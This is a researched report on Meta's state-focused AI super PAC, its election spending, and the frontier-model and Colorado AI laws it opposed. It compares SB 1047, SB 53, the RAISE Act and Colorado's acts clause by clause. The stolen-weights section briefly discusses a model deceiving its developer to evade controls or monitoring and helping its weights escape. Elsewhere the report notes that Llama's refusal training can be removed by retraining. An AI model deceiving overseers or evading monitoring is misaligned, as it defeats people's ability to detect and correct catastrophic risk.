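# Meta's American Technology Excellence Project and the state AI bills behind it

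## What Meta's super PAC is and what it was set up to do

The American Technology Excellence Project is a super PAC that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched in September 2025 to help elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates but may not give money to their campaigns. Meta put $45 million into the super PAC and took almost half of it back in the summer of 2026.

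Meta launched the super PAC during a dispute over how far individual states should regulate AI. The dispute centres on California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Colorado AI Act. The California and New York measures cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which such laws usually define by the computing power or money used to train them. The Colorado act covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Meta develops frontier models and also published the Llama series of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter. Much of the industry prefers preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the proposal failed to win enough votes, as the trade news site CIO Dive noted in its coverage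 of the launch.

### The launch

Meta announced the PAC on 23 September 2025 through an exclusive in Axios, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, were to run it and back candidates of both parties. Quartz, citing The New York Times, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials.

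Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios that the super PAC aims to defend American tech companies and the country's lead in technology, make the case for AI, and give parents control over how their children use apps and AI. The aim about parental control has little to do with frontier models. It matches a separate campaign, described on Meta's political engagement page, for laws that would require app stores to verify ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app.

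Meta's reasons for acting were the number of state AI bills, their inconsistency, and competition with China. Holland said the PAC was meant to fend off that year's 1,100 badly drafted state proposals, which could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened American innovation and investment. The patchwork argument is that differing state AI laws together burden companies more than one national rule would. Baker made the China point in a statement to CIO Dive, asking for state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries."

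Axios describes the 1,100 as tech policy proposals, while CIO Dive describes them as AI-related bills. Both are counting bills introduced, not laws that companies have to obey. Meta complains about a "patchwork" of child-safety laws as well as AI laws.

Outside observers saw the launch as a sign that the fight over AI policy had moved to the states. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that Washington was no longer where companies needed influence. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, found the industry's push "a bit surprising" because the proposed rules were not stringent. He suspected that companies were preparing for much bigger demands later. The committee started with a large budget and no named target, which fits Hansen's reading.

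### State races and the $65 million

Meta lists the American Technology Excellence Project as one of four Section 527 organisations through which it supports candidates for state office. Section 527 is the part of the US tax code that exempts groups whose main purpose is to influence elections. The other three are Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, and a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California.

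Press accounts that describe the money as meant for congressional races are therefore wrong. The mistake is easy to make because Meta also has an older committee, Meta PAC, which dates from 2011 and gives to federal candidates. Federal law bars corporations from donating directly to those candidates but allows them to fund super PACs, so Meta entered state politics by choice.

ProPublica's *California*, part of a database of tax filings by political groups, records the $45 million as arriving on 24 September 2025, the day after the launch. Meta gave its California committee another $20 million that year. The two sums add up to the $65 million that The New York Times reported in February 2026 and described as the company's biggest election investment to date. Anastasakos (2026) repeats the figure in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

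Some of the $45 million appears to have gone to two offshoots. Forge the Future Project has backed Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow has backed Democrats. ProPublica lists two payments of $2 million each from the parent PAC on 17 February 2026, and reports that the PAC has given about $6 million to other political groups. Each offshoot took in $2.75 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow*. By the end of March, Forge the Future Project had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow had spent $694,332.

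Judging by those sums, most of the offshoots' money seems to have come from the parent, but the two groups' state filings name Meta itself as the donor. Any money that did come through the parent is already included in the $45 million, so adding it to the $65 million would count it twice.

Meta then began to withdraw, and The New York Times reported in October 2026 that the company had received $25 million in refunds. According to Anastasakos, the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in two payments, in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. That left $23 million in the project and $17 million in the California committee, before subtracting what they had spent. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and declined to say why they happened.

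*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs working on congressional races also cut back sharply after the primaries, as public anger over data centres and jobs grew. Meta may have cut back for the same reason, or it may have put in more money than state races could use.

### Texas and Illinois

The best-documented spending was in two states that produced none of the four measures. In Texas, Forge the Future spent a little over $1.2 million on the Republican primaries of March 2026. According to a breakdown by Waltens, an editor at the news site Texas Scorecard, about $495,000 of that supported Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The group spent between $152,000 and $194,000 supporting each of three state Senate candidates, and a little over $200,000 in total supporting eight sitting members of the state House.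 Nearly all of the money went through one Virginia consulting firm, which bought digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

Hancock lost. Lee (2026) reported in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* that ten of the eleven legislative candidates won their primaries and advanced to the November ballot, while the other faced a special election in May. Eight of the eleven already held their seats, which makes the ten wins less impressive.

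Data centres were the pressing issue in Texas. The legislature had put them on its 2027 agenda after complaints about electricity prices and water, and The Texas Tribune pointed out that Meta owns data centre campuses in the state.

Making Our Tomorrow did worse in Illinois. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, a summary of state filings, lists a single contribution of $750,000 from Meta and $561,032 of spending by 9 March 2026. The money supported four Democrats in state House primaries: Paul Kendrick, Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and the incumbent Jaime Andrade. Their names come from Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, an automated news summary and so a weaker source than the filings. The measures it lists as coming before Illinois legislators include taxes on social media, a two-year halt to data centre incentives and limits on algorithms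 for minors, but nothing on frontier models.

Three of the four lost. Kearney lost by 59 per cent to 41, and Braun lost a four-way race to Demi Palecek, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. Andrade lost to Miguel Alvelo Rivera, whom United Working Families congratulated as the nominee in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). Kendrick seems to have won, since the Illinois Federation of Teachers later endorsed Kendrick as the Democrat in that district. Kendrick had received the largest share of the committee's early advertising, about $142,000 of the first $340,000.

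### November 2026

The clearest general election results come from California, where Meta's money did well through a different committee, California Leads. Meta and Google mostly funded the committee, which spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* that almost all the candidates favoured by the new tech-funded committees won. California Leads is not among the four organisations that Meta lists as its own, so its victories are evidence of what Meta's money can do in a state legislature, but not of how effective the American Technology Excellence Project is.

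It is hard to tell from the November results alone how much the money affected the races. Tech-funded committees in California mostly won by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts, according to political analysts in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). The real contest in those districts comes before November.

The effect is clearer in Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April, Ada Briceño, a labour leader endorsed by the state party, led the closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in Briceño's own polling. Between then and the June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat. Briceño told Wolffe that the money had "absolutely" decided the primary.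 The claim is plausible because Pulido's own campaign spent only $600,000, though a defeated candidate has every reason to believe it.

Election coverage more often mentions another committee, Leading the Future, whose results are not Meta's. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It works on congressional races and wants national AI rules that override state laws. The AI company Anthropic backs its opponent, Public First, which favours stronger safeguards.

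The most prominent fight between those two networks involved one of the four measures, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the act, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates lost their largest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Neither result should be attributed to Meta.

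### Candidates and bills

The PAC supports candidates, while Meta's own lobbyists and trade groups work on the text of bills. Meta has to disclose its own lobbyists' activity. It also names well over a hundred associations that it belongs to or works with, including NetChoice, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the chambers of commerce of California and Colorado. Meta says that membership does not mean it agrees with every position a group takes. A TechNet letter opposing a bill is therefore much weaker evidence of Meta's position than of TechNet's.

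The separation is less clear among the people involved. Follow the Money IL lists a Brian Rice of Washington as chair of Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, and Meta's vice president of public policy has the same name.

The PAC is not known to have named any bill it opposes. Meta mentioned none at the launch, and Holland could not yet say which states would come first. After the Texas primary, Waltens noted that Meta had still not set out its legislative priorities there. Journalists made the links to particular bills. For example, *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* (Bowden, 2025) connected the launch with SB 53.

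A committee can influence legislation without naming any bills, most simply by electing people who already agree with it. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs were doing this in congressional races: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Tiffany Muller, who leads End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with the Democrats, told Lee that large spending also discourages officeholders from opposing the industry behind it, even if none of the money is spent on their races. She said the money has the most effect in legislative races in small media markets. Neither effect leaves a record linking the spending to a vote on a particular bill, so any claim that the PAC "fought" one of the four measures is hard to support.

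The claim cannot be true of SB 1047, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, a year before the PAC existed. The bill is part of the PAC's background because it was the first time a state legislature came close to regulating frontier models over the industry's objections. When the PAC launched, Colorado's act had already been enacted, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act had passed their legislatures and were awaiting a governor's decision.

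## What the four state measures require and what became of them

As of December 2026, only one of the four measures is in force: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York and Colorado each replaced the law they had first passed, and both replacements take effect on 1 January 2027.

The California and New York measures deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Colorado's laws do not, and can apply even to a simple program that scores job applicants. In all three states the attorney general is the main enforcer.

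| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk, incident reports in 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Vetoed September 2024 |
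| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Published safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk, incident reports in 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Signed December 2025, since replaced |
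| RAISE Act, 2026 text | As SB 53 | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of AI that weighs in consequential decisions | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments, notices | Fines under consumer protection law | Replaced by SB 26-189 |
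| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of automated tools that influence consequential decisions | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review | Penalties under consumer protection law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### SB 1047

The bill that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

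Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

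Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a protocol for testing it and managing its risks. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess it and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

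The duty to take reasonable care against critical harm would have been especially hard to meet for open-weight models, because it extended to copies and many altered versions, no matter who held them. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer such as Meta would have had to judge what others might do with them. Publishing the weights would not have broken the shutdown duty, which covered only copies under the developer's control.

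If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a developer could not have used its contracts to shift the liability to customers.

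Still, the bill would not have made a developer liable merely because its model contributed to a disaster. The developer would also have had to break one of the bill's requirements, many of which called only for reasonable care. In judging that care, a court would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model.

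### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and has no test of how people use a model, so it does little to answer the objection Newsom raised. It differs from SB 1047 in how much developers have to do.

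Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer under the law. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, are "large" frontier developers and have most of the duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027.

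The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

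A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing such risks. The framework must describe, among other things, which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous and how it reduces the danger, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased weights. The company must then follow its framework, but the law does not set a minimum level of caution, so a company that sets a lax threshold for danger and keeps to it can comply.

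These companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models inside the company. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Only large frontier developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

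The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks.

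SB 53 does not impose a general duty of reasonable care, ban the release of dangerous models, or require a shutdown capability or outside audits. A company must, however, disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. Two provisions are relevant to the patchwork argument. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules.

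Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

### The RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). That bill had more in common with SB 1047 and covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger one, also counted as frontier models.

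Under that text, a developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and "deploy" included the company's own use of the model. Developers had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's limits for a $100 million model. The bill did not provide for damages or let private parties sue under it.

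Lawmakers softened the bill before they voted. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that they had removed outside audits and whistleblower protection. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted more changes to the RAISE Act and got them through a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill as passed after legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill amending it. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers committed to making the changes in January, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained. In a memorandum, she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency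 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Hochul signed the second bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill moved the RAISE Act's effective date to 1 January 2027. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the postponement.

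The amendment replaced the original provisions with new ones, many of them copied from SB 53. New York now has California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk, and nearly the same list of topics for a safety framework. Lawmakers also copied the opening findings, including the mention of wildfire forecasting as a benefit of AI. The amendment removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk and changed the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

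New York kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. It also set up an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large frontier developers must file a statement with this office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is very small for a business with over $500 million in revenue.

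### Stolen model weights

Suppose thieves copy the weights of an unreleased frontier model, and no one has been harmed yet. SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if the theft had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The June 2025 version of RAISE had almost the same rule. The theft would probably have met that test if the model could help with weapons or major cyberattacks, since the thieves could try to remove its safeguards.

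SB 53 does not require a report of stolen model weights unless the theft results in death or bodily injury, because its definition of a critical safety incident excludes other weight thefts. New York adopted the same definition in 2026, so its shorter reporting deadline does not apply to those thefts either. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also covers only critical safety incidents.

The answer could change if the model itself helped the weights escape. Both laws require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The report is required even if no one is injured.

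California's law may also expose an ordinary theft in other ways. An employee responsible for managing these risks could report it to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the theft showed that the company had failed to follow the security practices in its own framework, the company could be fined. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements and could try to close the gap that way.

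The gap is a weakness because both legislatures justified incident reporting as a way to tell the authorities about emerging risks, and a report that comes only after stolen weights have contributed to a death is a poor early warning. However, the narrower definition will be easier for companies to apply, because they do not have to decide whether a theft has "demonstrably" increased a risk.

### Colorado's two laws

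Governor Jared Polis signed the original Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on traits such as race, sex or disability. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in consequential decisions about a person's job, housing, credit, health care, education or similar interests.

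A business that met the act's specific requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to a New Mexico Legislature summary. The attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption. Private individuals could not have sued under the act.

Colorado postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Before the new date, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court. Two accounts differ on what held up enforcement, though both may be correct. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Such an order is not a final ruling that the act was unlawful. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* instead cites Attorney General Phil Weiser's confirmation that the state would not enforce the act that summer.

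Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted at the time that xAI's suit was still pending and could delay the new law beyond 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is mostly about telling people when automated tools affect decisions about them and giving them a way to respond. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Developers must tell the businesses that use their tools about the tools' intended uses, kinds of training data and limitations.

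The new law does not treat advertising, search, product recommendations or content moderation as consequential decisions, which leaves much of Meta's core business outside it. General-purpose chatbots are also exempt if they are not marketed or intended for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way.

Under the old act, a Colorado employer whose software scores 500 job applications so that recruiters read only the top 50 would have needed a risk management programme. It would also have had to tell applicants about the AI, publish a statement about the systems it used, and assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of a modification, as HR Dive reported when Polis signed the act. If the employer discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Rejected applicants would have had the right to an explanation,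 to correct wrong data and to appeal.

Under the new law, the employer must give notice before using the software, though a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days, it must give each of the 450 applicants whom the software screened out a plain-language explanation of the decision and the software's role. These applicants can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request a human review. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", but the reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the software's score. The employer must keep records for three years.

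The new law does not require the employer to run an impact assessment to look for discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a rejected applicant may have trouble spotting a biased pattern from one explanation. If the software only summarised applications for recruiters, without scoring, ranking or recommending anyone, the employer would not even have to give applicants the notice.

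The attorney general enforces the new law, and applicants cannot sue under it. Businesses get a period to correct violations, which the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) listed as 60 days in its summary of the bill before final passage.

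## Meta's objections to each measure and its lobbying record

Meta openly opposed SB 1047 and explained why in a five-page letter. It later called SB 53 "a positive step", although it lobbied on the bill, according to press reports. It also lobbied in New York on bills like the RAISE Act, but appears to have published no position on that act or on either of Colorado's laws.

### The letter on SB 1047

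Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer and a vice president for policy, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener in June 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as the first time Meta had publicly attacked a state's plans to regulate AI. In a sentence quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Sherman argued that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that startups and small businesses use, rely on standards that did not exist, and "introduce regulatory fragmentation".

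Lawmakers kept amending SB 1047 that summer, so which text Sherman was criticising depends on the date of the letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) dates it to June, and the Washington Examiner says it was sent on a Tuesday. Going by the amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a letter sent on 4 June would have addressed the bill as the Senate passed it, one sent on 11 or 18 June the text of 5 June, and one sent on 25 June the text of 20 June. All these versions came before the August amendments, which softened the bill.

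The text of 20 June would have required a developer to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to send the protocol to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

### Testing without agreed benchmarks

Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This objection is serious because a company would have had to devise its own tests of, say, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. After a disaster, the attorney general could have argued that the tests were inadequate and sought a large penalty. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer, made a similar complaint at an event covered in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI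 models*, saying it would be hard to know what compliance required.

Wiener's fullest reply went to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had also said that the standards did not yet exist. His letter, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), cited the testing commitments that the largest developers had made to the White House and in Seoul, and draft guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. Wiener argued that the bill's requirements could develop along with the field because the bill referred to NIST standards and industry practice, and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law.

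Sherman was largely right about the state of testing in June 2024. NIST released its draft in July, after the letter, and had not finalized it when Wiener cited it. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out that the required risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The lack of an agreed benchmark was therefore a better argument for a forgiving legal standard than for no law.

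The August amendments moved in that direction by replacing "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care, but they could not supply the missing benchmarks.

### Responsibility for open-weight models

Meta also objected to being held liable for what other people did with its models. In the letter, Meta complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", according to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article. Meta argued that developers who feared such liability would be less willing to publish their models.

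Understanding AI explained in July 2024 how this could happen. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals with some further training. The bill's duties covered these copies too. If Meta had to give reasonable assurance about copies it could not control, the only sure way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. The article compared this requirement to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb. It also said a court was unlikely to let a company offset the harm from a cyberattack with the model's value in defending other systems.

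The problem was still hypothetical for Meta. The largest Llama model at the time had 405 billion parameters and had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Meta's next generation of models could easily have crossed it.

Nathan Calvin, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, which sponsored the bill, thought Meta should bear this responsibility. He told the Chronicle that a company that imposed such a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should be ready to answer for the consequences. Wiener called the liability "extremely narrow" and said developers would probably face lawsuits after a catastrophe anyway; the bill was meant to make them test first.

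Both sides compared AI developers to carmakers. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, said that a manufacturer is liable when a defective car injures someone. Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill was more like blaming the manufacturer for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Midha's comparison is closer to what happens when someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, but it leaves out the scale of harm the bill addressed and a developer's inability to recall weights once people have copied them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might block some releases, and said that if it stopped a company, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

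Amendments addressed only part of this objection. In June the Assembly committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, which removed the fear that every downloaded model would need a kill switch. The final bill also treated heavily retrained versions as new models with their own developers, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less retraining than that. The change to a reasonable care standard made the developer's duty easier to meet but did not remove it.

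The objection is persuasive coming from Meta only if the company intends to publish its most powerful models. If Meta kept them private, it would have little reason to worry about altered copies, and startups would lose access because of Meta's own decision.

### Startups and the threat to leave

Sherman wrote that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Wiener answered, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements are accurate. Few startups could spend $100 million training a model, so the bill would have covered almost none of them. Sherman's point was that startups build on models that larger companies give away, and would suffer if those companies stopped.

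How much they would have suffered is uncertain. Models below the threshold would have remained available, and cheaper computing would have let developers train stronger ones without spending $100 million. Understanding AI thought the most likely result was a market with powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. No amendment addressed this concern directly, because the outcome depended on how companies like Meta would respond to the liability rules.

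Some small companies did fear being held liable themselves. Carlos Gaitan, who runs the weather forecasting company Benchmark Labs, worried about being liable if an arsonist used one of its forecasts. His fear was far-fetched because the bill did not cover the company's models and excluded harm from information available elsewhere.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also warned that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener pointed out that it applied to any covered developer doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office. He added that companies had made similar threats over California's privacy law and had not carried them out.

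### From the August amendments to the veto

Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August 2024. The amendments changed the legal standard and removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented them as a response to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener said the amendments took account of concerns raised by Anthropic, which had proposed specific changes in a July letter.

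Meta seemed less interested in bargaining. A week earlier, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). McKinley said Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but remained worried about the bill's effect on innovation, particularly in open source. The company declined to discuss the new amendments.

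Groups connected with Meta continued to oppose the bill. In a joint letter asking Newsom to veto it, the trade association CCIA (2024) argued that the amendments made only marginal changes and still left developers with "untenable liability risks". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that Meta helped found, said the bill would burden open-source work and make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Both arguments repeat points from Sherman's letter.

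When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Meta told The Verge that it was "pleased". It said the bill would have stifled innovation, eliminated jobs and broken with California's tradition of open-source development.

The Markup found that Meta, Google and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. Those protections would have helped employees report dangers and would not have limited what a company could release.

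### SB 53

Meta's praise for SB 53 does not show what it wanted while legislators were still writing the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic among the bill's registered supporters for a hearing on 11 September 2025, but did not list Meta on either side. Meta's absence is weak evidence of neutrality, because Meta was also missing from the committee's list of SB 1047's opponents in June 2024, the same month that Sherman wrote to Wiener.

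Several of Meta's trade groups did take a position. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, and set out their requests in a joint letter. The request closest to Sherman's objections was for the bill to make clear that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The groups also wanted:

- at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty
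- more time to investigate incidents
- stronger protection for trade secrets
- no special whistleblower rules for AI companies

They also complained that the $500 million revenue threshold left out small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. This complaint is in tension with the 2024 warnings about startups, because covering small developers would have put new duties on some of the companies the industry said it was protecting.

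By the time of the hearing, lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents. They had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They had also limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, which created the gap in coverage of stolen model weights. The enacted law kept the revenue threshold, the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower rules despite the groups' objections.

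None of these changes can safely be credited to Meta. The technology site Dataconomy reported that Meta's lobbying in 2025 had focused on SB 53, which could mean trying to defeat the bill, change it or simply follow it closely. Wolffe's *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money* reports that Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland did not comment when asked in September 2025 whether the company opposed any of the bills then before Newsom.

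Wolffe also reported that Meta spent $219,800 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, without saying where. The context suggests California, but the number looks too low to be Meta's total there. Meta appears to have spent $518,605 on direct lobbying in the state between April and June alone, and at least $1,036,728 in the first nine months of the year. Those sums cover all of Meta's interests in Sacramento, including child safety and social media, so none of them measures its spending on SB 53.

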